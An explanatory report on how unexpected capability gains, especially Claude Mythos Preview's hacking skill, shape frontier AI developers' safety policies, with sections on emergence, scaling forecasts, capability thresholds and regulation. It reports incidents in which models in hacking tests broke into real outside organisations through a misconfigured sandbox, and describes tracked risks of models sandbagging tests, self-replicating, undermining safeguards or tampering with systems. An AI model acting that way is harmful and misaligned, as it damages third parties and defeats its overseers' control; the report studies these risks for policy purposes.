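# How unplanned capability gains change the safety policies of AI developers

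## What is an unplanned capability gain, and what would count as a change of policy?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a general-purpose language model, Claude Mythos Preview, but decided not to offer it to the public, mainly because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not trained the model to do this, and attributes the skill to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy.

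Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. A developer's planned strategy is what it has decided to build, in what order, and how it means to release it. Most frontier developers also have a safety policy (or frontier safety framework), a set of written rules on which dangers the company tests for and what it must do when it finds them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy in September of that year. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

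AI developers base both their strategy and their safety policies on guesses about what their next models will be able to do. An unplanned capability gain is a significant new ability that the developer neither aimed for nor scheduled. In response, the developer may deal only with the model that has the ability, without changing its rules, or it may rewrite the rules.

### How developers build a model, and where the rules apply

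Development starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of writing and code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Mythos Preview, describes that model's pretraining data as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models. At this stage, a model picks up skills from the text without developers choosing them one by one.

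Post-training comes next, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Someone chooses which tasks to include, so reinforcement learning is the natural place to check whether a developer aimed at an ability.

Along the way developers save copies of the unfinished model, called snapshots, and evaluate them. Anthropic runs its tests for weapons-related abilities on several snapshots, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model's refusals would otherwise mask what it can do. (A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capability, such as limited access, misuse filters, monitoring or isolation.)

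Developers usually let their own staff use a model before customers can. This is called internal deployment, and it can also happen without a public release. Internal deployment of Mythos Preview began on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the model was announced. Before it began, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems, which it had never done at that stage. Release comes last, and a developer can release a model to every customer or only to a few chosen partners.

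METR finds that safety policies typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after it. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which are capability levels, set in advance, at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. A careful developer designs its tests to trigger a warning somewhat below the dangerous level, and the gap between the two is the safety buffer. A large enough jump in capability between one test and the next can take a model past the whole buffer.

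The effect of a rule depends on which stage it covers. OpenAI's policy, in the version that METR describes, has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs security controls during development, but needs the full safeguards against severe harm only before deployment. At "Critical", safeguards apply during development whether or not the company plans to release the model. A model that is High but not Critical is therefore subject to lighter rules if it is kept in the laboratory than if it is deployed.

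### Fast gains and accidents

Even a very fast gain can be planned for. In November 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the cyber capabilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A developer that planned for this trend would not be surprised by a model that matched it, but Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above it.

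Even so, the Mythos gain was unplanned mainly in its size and timing, and much less so in its kind. AISI described Mythos Preview as a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly, and Anthropic had been running hacking tests on its models since February 2025. But a company can test every new model for hacking skill and still draw up its release schedule on the assumption that the results will be unremarkable.

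*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) hypothesises that this was the first model to go through serious reinforcement learning on cyberattack and defence, and that most of the improvement came from that training. If so, Anthropic aimed at the ability, and only its extent could have been a surprise. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), instead attributes the skill to strong coding and reasoning. The model certainly improved in general. It scored 97.6% on a US mathematical olympiad, against 42.3% for its predecessor, and hacking practice would hardly explain that gain. Such practice could still have added to the model's hacking skill. Outsiders cannot determine whether it did, because Anthropic describes its training data as a proprietary mix. The company's account is better supported, mainly because the company knows what it trained on.

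Accidents can also be confused with unplanned capability gains. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises that should have been sealed off from the internet, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They got in through weak passwords and entry points that required no password. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) classes the episode as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to train the models to behave as intended. The harm was real, but the incidents revealed no ability that the company had not already measured, and the obvious remedy is better isolation and monitoring.

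*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues more broadly that a substantial share of near-term cyber risk from AI is a problem of containment and deployment, which organisations can work on without owning a frontier model. A developer that tightens its test environments after an accident of this kind is responding to the accident, which is weak evidence of how it would respond to a new capability.

### Three routes

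Unplanned gains reach a developer by different routes, and the route affects which rules apply.

An unplanned capability gain can be a by-product of general training. Mythos Preview is the standard example. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the improvements that make a model better at repairing software also make it better at attacking it. A developer therefore cannot easily get one ability without the other.

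In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that an internal research prototype, never intended for public release, had taken part in a break-in at another company during a test. Rules that take effect at release do not cover such a model. One of Anthropic's three incidents also involved a research model with no planned general release, and Anthropic says that it routinely tests such prototypes.

**A gain made by someone else.** Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that some observers have pointed out that GPT-5.5 is on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. But whether a rival has caught up depends on the test. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 on ExploitBench, which measures how well models exploit software flaws. The same paper cites an AISI finding that two Chinese models perform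 about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. A developer that holds a model back therefore keeps the ability scarce for roughly that long.

The same capability gain can be unplanned in different ways for different companies. The gain in Mythos Preview was a by-product for Anthropic, while other developers had to deal with it as a rival's gain.

### Exception, amendment, change of premise

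The most limited response is an exception, in which the developer handles one model differently and leaves its rules unchanged. Anthropic made an exception when it changed its planned strategy for Mythos Preview and withheld the model. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

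An amendment rewrites a rule. The RSP, for example, had a threshold for models that could "significantly help" capable groups make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already passed this threshold because they made such groups more productive in general. It said it would probably revise the wording. According to Anthropic's list of changes, version 3.3 of the policy, in force from 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for novel weapons.

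A change of premise is a deeper change, in which the developer gives up an assumption on which the whole policy rests. It is the closest an AI company comes to what armed forces would call a change of doctrine, their settled view of how to use their tools. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original RSP committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The pledge depended on the assumption that one company could bind itself whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports part of an executive's reasoning, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

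The pledge may not have been that firm. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On this view, version 3.0 used an option that had been there from the start. The warning weakens any charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it does less to show that nothing fundamental changed. A revisable policy is still based on its existing assumptions until someone revises them, and Anthropic had kept the pledge in its policy for more than two years.

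Exceptions, amendments and changes of premise can be told apart by how the developer handles the next model with the same ability. After an exception, the developer has to decide again. After an amendment, a written rule covers the case. A change of premise alters the reasons for having such rules at all, so developers tend to drop several of them at once.

Some responses fall between these categories. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals three tiers of access to its models' advanced hacking abilities. The programme is more than an exception because it also covers future models, but it is less than an amendment because it works through terms of access rather than the safety policy's thresholds.

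### Direction and response lag

A policy can tighten or loosen at any of these depths, and one revision can do both. Version 3.0 loosened the RSP by dropping the pause, but it also added a duty to publish regular Risk Reports on the dangers from all the company's models and called for fuller assessments of overall risk. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent. Both descriptions are accurate, so it makes more sense to judge each provision separately than to label the whole document. The weapons threshold is a similar case. Wording that excludes general gains in productivity would loosen the written policy by letting more models pass as safe, although Anthropic said it only aimed to write down what it had meant.

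The response lag is the time from the discovery of a capability to a change in the rules that govern it. A company can change how it handles a capability much sooner than it changes the rules. OpenAI disclosed its break-in on 21 July 2026, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records and stopped all its hacking evaluations. For the weapons threshold, the lag was at least 49 days, the time between the concession in the system card and the new version of the policy. It may have been longer, because the lag should be counted from when someone inside the company notices the problem, and staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks by the time the system card came out.

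Dates can also mislead when a developer revises its policy often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026. Four span the twenty months from September 2023 to May 2025. The other five took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, with at most 43 days between consecutive versions. At that pace, a revision would have followed almost any event within weeks, so a revision is good evidence of a response to a capability gain only if the new text addresses that capability or the developer cites it as a reason.

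Version 3.0 took effect on the day Mythos Preview became available to Anthropic's staff, but the rewrite must have begun earlier. The company and its executives cited competitors and two years' experience with the old policy as their reasons. The shared date isn't evidence enough that the model prompted the rewrite, but it may have done so, because Anthropic had already seen signs during training that the model would be unusually strong.

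## Why do developers fail to see some capabilities coming?

AI developers can forecast quite well how accurately their next model will predict text. They are much worse at forecasting what it will be able to do, which is what capability thresholds are based on.

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better prediction. Loss falls along a regular curve, called a scaling law, as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares these inputs to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, since increasing them all together improves the result and a shortage of one holds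 it back. This regularity makes a large model a safer investment, because a company can estimate the return on its computing power before paying for it.

A language model's loss is an average over every kind of text, and any one task is a tiny part of that, so a model can get much better at a task while its loss barely changes. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season.

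### Many steps, one result

Simple arithmetic explains part of the surprise. If a task has 32 steps that must all succeed, and a model completes each step independently with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p^32.

| Success rate per step (p) | Success rate for the whole task (p^32) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Suppose a task has 32 steps, and a model must get every step right, with the same independent chance of success on each. As that chance rises from 80% to 90%, a tester who counts only finished tasks sees almost no change. Between 90% and 98%, the model goes from nearly always failing the task to succeeding more often than not. A small error in forecasting the success rate per step can therefore produce a large error in forecasting the success rate on the whole task. A developer that expects 95% per step,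 give or take three points, has to allow for anything from 7% to 52% on the whole task.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three of ten attempts. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about one attempt in five. This estimate is only a rough guide, because real attacks have a few especially hard steps and a model can sometimes go back and repair a mistake.

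In an interview that thetranscriptdesk published as *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, who works on post-training at OpenAI, also links how sudden recent progress feels to reliability and lower error rates per step. Users notice the same effect. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in January that the latest models had improved only incrementally, but "in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", making many harder coding problems suddenly solvable.

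### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden jumps in capability are real. An early example from Ganguli and colleagues was arithmetic in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was correct 80% of the time.

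*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collects dozens of cases. In one case, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers wrongly suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times the training computation.

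Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps were a "mirage" created by the way researchers scored the tests. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their main claim, that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", whereas continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change. When a model is tested on addition, for example, exact-match scoring gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so steady improvement on each digit appears as a long run of near-zero scores followed by a steep climb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same contrast between accuracy, which jumps, and the probabilities that a model gives to individual tokens, which follow a smooth curve.

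Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this when they reported that, on six of their tasks, loss was improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They had also anticipated the objection, pointing out that scores jump on many classification tasks too, where the lack of partial credit is a weaker explanation. The improvement in loss also didn't let them predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply.

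In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested the claim that sudden capability gains are a mirage created by the choice of metric. They rescored snapshots of their models on two exam-style benchmarks using two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Both measures still rose or fell sharply once pretraining loss dropped below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all.

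*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) disagrees with both camps. It finds that the same data and settings can produce a sudden or a gradual improvement depending on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. The runs cluster roughly into those that have learned a concept and those that have not, even under continuous metrics. On this account, increasing scale changes the odds that a model learns a concept. The experiments used toy models and partly reset language models because training many large models from scratch would cost too much, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to frontier models.

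The critics were right that scoring creates much of the suddenness, but the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for a safety policy. An attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps has not taken over the network. If the rate of completed attacks jumps, so does the danger, even if every underlying quantity changed smoothly. Schaeffer's result is most useful to developers who already track the individual steps, because they can raise an alarm as success per step climbs from 90% to 95%. It helps little with a task that nobody has thought to break into steps.

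### What forecasters can do now

Many researchers now predict a model's loss from computing power, then its task scores from that loss. The second step is less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that models with the same loss tend to score alike, but that the relationship is "far from absolute". When an ability emerges, developers cannot extrapolate from cheap experiments on small models, because the curve that fitted those models no longer applies to large ones. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the flat part of the curve, where models of different sizes perform the same, and still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

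Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, also makes capabilities harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites findings that post-training often brings out latent abilities, and that models built with similar amounts of computation therefore differ widely. A developer can't determine which abilities a model will have from the amount of computation alone.

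### Transfer

A model can gain one ability while learning another. To repair a flaw in a program, a programmer has to work out which input triggers it and what the program then does wrong. An attacker needs the same knowledge, which fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview's hacking skill as a by-product. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recall in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a month before the launch, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had succeeded close to 0% of the time at developing exploits on its own, so anyone extrapolating from its scores would have seen little sign of the improvement to come.

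Training gains also transfer unevenly, so developers can't assume that a general improvement will raise every ability by a similar amount. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared progress before and after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Progress sped up on three of its four measures. The exception came from a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

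### Elicitation and the limits of tests

Elicitation means drawing out an ability a model already has, using better prompts, better tools, further training or more time to work. Some of these methods fail on small models. According to Wei and colleagues, asking a model to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that GPT-4 proved able to use such written reasoning productively, which led the company to train for it and eventually to build reasoning models.

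Developers who watch only pretraining loss can miss very large gains from work done after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's models went from completing software tasks that would take a human programmer 4 minutes to ones that would take about 6 hours, a roughly ninetyfold increase, according to the METR estimates in Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

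A test result applies only to the tools and effort used in the test. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its network attack test. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected more tokens to improve it further. A well-funded user could in principle get better performance from the model than the developer's tests did, without any more training.

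Tests can also run out of hard questions. METR estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, but the estimate ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee notes that this made it impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting for METR that abilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Adding harder tasks helps only for a while. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast future models' scores on tests that would challenge them, because nobody has written those tests yet.

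Abilities that no test covers are a bigger safety problem than tests that have become too easy, because a developer can see when a model gets everything right. Test designers cover only the abilities they have thought of. Ganguli and colleagues warned that whole areas of competence can go unnoticed until someone happens to provide an input that brings them out. Their example was AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-play. Players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any subject, which gave them access to everything GPT-3 could do. Even tests in the right field can miss a dangerous ability, such as combining skills. AISI built its network attack test because expert-level hacking exercises test skills separately, whereas real attackers have to combine dozens of steps.

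### When the trend itself bends

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from the amount of computing power and data used to train it, for a given training method. They don't predict when a company will improve the method or buy more computers, so a trend over time can change abruptly.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of the company's base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, on a sample of its own code kept out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast.

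GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. OpenAI saw what it calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems one after another. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. This modest improvement in prediction accompanied the change from a fluent chatbot to a system that does original mathematics, although post-training contributed much of that change.

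Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. The fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. If dangerous abilities grow in step with the fall in loss, a safety buffer that gave a developer seven months' warning under the old trend would give one month under the new one. Abilities may grow even faster than loss falls. Loss has a minimum that nobody knows, and OpenAI expects smaller reductions to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach it.

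Even with a correct forecast of loss, the company would not have known what to test for. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and admits about the next ones that "we may not be testing for them today".

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to AI doing the research. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) similarly suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The nearly flat loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, the acceleration was probably a much greater surprise outside OpenAI than inside, because the company knew what research and hardware it had in reserve, while outsiders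 could not see its loss figures until it published them in November 2026.

Part of the bend could be an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord has raised this possibility and that the sample of code is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. OpenAI may also not have corrected for a change in its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the earlier part of the curve but would not explain a break in 2026.

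The length of tasks that models can complete also began to grow faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, estimated that it was growing tenfold a year in early 2026. At that rate it doubles about every three and a half months, compared with about every seven months on METR's earlier trend. Forecasts from such benchmarks can be too high as well as too low. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares these forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the models handle much shorter tasks in real work. Between June and October, the length of tasks that models completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. A developer that planned for the steepest trend would therefore impose some safeguards long before they were needed, and would still have to guess which abilities to guard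 against.

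## What do written safety policies say about capabilities nobody expected?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each built their safety policy around a short list of dangers. If a model improves more than expected in a listed field, such as biology, the company's tests should detect this, and the policy sets out what to do next. The policy may not require the company to do anything about a new ability outside the list.

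Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4 of the RSP, in force since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules, which it has said it will rewrite. Its second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, the fourth version the company has listed since May 2024.

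### Dangers with a threshold

| Danger | Anthropic, RSP | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Under research | Listed, but the tiers describe mainly biology and chemistry | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of people | No | No | Listed, without tiers | Yes |
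| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes, under loss of control | Yes |
| Sabotage or loss of control | Yes | Under research | Yes, provisionally | Yes |

The RSP has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with Californian law, whereas it describes the RSP as a statement of what best practice should be.

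Most thresholds describe what a model can do alone or help someone do. OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model can reach Critical by building working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. Anthropic's revised threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place, but not if it only makes the team more productive in general.

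Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it sees the pace of AI progress double, or expects it to, plausibly because of automation, so a forecast can trigger the rule before the acceleration happens. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July wording excludes a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep the overall pace unchanged.

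In version 3.1 of its safety policy, Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels below its critical capability levels for weapons and for automated research and misalignment. These capture risks that are significant but less than severe. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) also describes stricter security for three types of capability. A tracked level gives the company a chance to respond to an unexpected gain before the risk becomes severe, but only in fields that already have such a level.

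### OpenAI's tracked and research categories

OpenAI sets thresholds only for what it calls tracked categories, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A danger has to meet five criteria to qualify:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
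- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could do the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

Dangers that don't meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking can become research categories, which means OpenAI studies the threat and develops tests for it. The five current categories cover models that act alone over long periods, deliberately underperform on tests, survive and copy themselves without human help, undermine safeguards, or assist with nuclear or radiological weapons.

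An unforeseen ability will probably fail the first two criteria when it first appears, because nobody has worked out how it could cause harm or written a test for it. The framework would then let OpenAI release the model while studying the danger. This approach is reasonable for speculative threats, since no company can prepare for every conceivable one, but it is slow if a model already has the ability.

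Research categories have some practical effect. For example, if a model is High in any tracked category, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI can also remove categories, as it did in 2025 when it dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because it did not meet the criteria. OpenAI brought the risk back as manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, but without tiers, because it considers monitoring after release more useful than testing before it.

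### What triggers a new assessment

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly covers unexpected capability gains. OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release, as well as updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But someone must notice the increase before the rule applies. OpenAI's second framework helps a little by allowing quick tests whenever the company updates a model or has reason to think the model's risks have changed.

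Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it looks at factors such as the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores. It repeats the full assessment only if the model is materially more capable and the company believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This process could miss a narrow new skill that hardly changes the general benchmarks. Google DeepMind may also run lighter versions of its danger tests at this stage, but these would catch such a skill only in the fields they cover.

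Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Because the 30 days start when the company makes that determination, the analysis can come more than 30 days after the capability appeared.

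The reports do cover some models that customers cannot use. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the August report described two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, one of which staff were using heavily. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents.

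### Who decides, and who can change the rules

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risks are acceptable. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, need to approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

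OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The group cannot block a decision by withholding its advice. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI also has a fast track for risks that develop rapidly. Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in April. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the section as thin, because the company still relies on its own judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

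The executives who apply the rules also play a large part in changing them. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to change the Preparedness Framework after the advisory group makes a recommendation, and reviews the document at least once a year. Google DeepMind promises periodic reviews and expects its framework to "evolve substantially".

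These procedures let the three companies respond quickly to an unexpected capability, but also let them relax a rule that a new model has made inconvenient. None of them needs outside consent to do either.

### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, because the testers may not have elicited it. OpenAI reports that it has therefore treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence.

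A company that acts on dangers it cannot rule out gives a model stronger safeguards when the evidence is unclear, and keeps them until someone shows that the model does not need them. Under an ordinary threshold, the model would keep its lighter safeguards until someone demonstrated the danger. The stricter practice makes an unexpected gain in a listed field less likely to go unguarded, because the company does not have to prove the gain before it responds. However, OpenAI describes what it has done "out of an abundance of caution" and does not promise to do the same every time.

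Anthropic moved in a similar direction in October 2024. Version 2.0 of its RSP required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

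Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk distinguish between models assessed as having reached a capability level and models assessed as not having reached it. An inconclusive result fits neither category. This matters in practice because Google could not rule out various thresholds for Gemini 4 Argon, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

If developers can no longer confirm that any new model is below a capability threshold, they will have to treat every model as dangerous or make finer judgements. The threshold will no longer help them choose which models need extra protection, and safety will depend on how good the safeguards are.

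### What the law adds

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose AI a way to comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The chapter deals with unforeseen dangers mainly by requiring these providers to look for them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, has compared the Code with company policies. According to its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), companies that sign the Code must use a structured process to list risks, based partly on what the model can do. Its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) adds that they must set a clear and measurable threshold for each risk they identify. A company that discovers a danger should therefore soon set a threshold for it under the Code.

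The Code also applies before release. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) says that signatories must weigh the risks when they decide whether to develop, release or use a model. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) describes a duty to apply safeguards throughout a model's life. METR (2025) has published a template for safety frameworks, based mainly on this chapter, with a section for estimating when models will reach higher risk tiers. If a company fills in that section, its dated forecast can later be compared with what happens.

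OpenAI applies these duties through its Frontier Governance Framework. When it accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as new abilities after further training, has materially undermined those reasons, it reassesses the risks and updates its report on the model as appropriate. It also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

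California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and it also covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Companies still largely choose their own safety measures. Anthropic, which supported the law, argues that it stops companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices. Partly to comply with SB 53, OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its framework, and its reasons for them, within 30 days.

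The legal documents also set a lower threshold for harm. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, covers risks of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The threshold in OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An unexpected ability is therefore more likely to count as dangerous under the Frontier Governance Framework.

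### How long a safety buffer lasts

A developer that discovers a gain in time still needs to build safeguards before the model becomes dangerous. Suppose that its tests raise an alarm when a model has 1/B of the dangerous level of ability, and that ability doubles every d months. After t months, ability has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). The buffer runs out when this factor equals B:

t = d × log₂(B)

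The developer has to fit two delays into this time. A model might pass the alarm level just after a test, and the developer would not find out until the next one. The developer then needs time to build the safeguards and check that they work. The buffer is large enough only if the testing interval plus the building time is no more than d × log₂(B).

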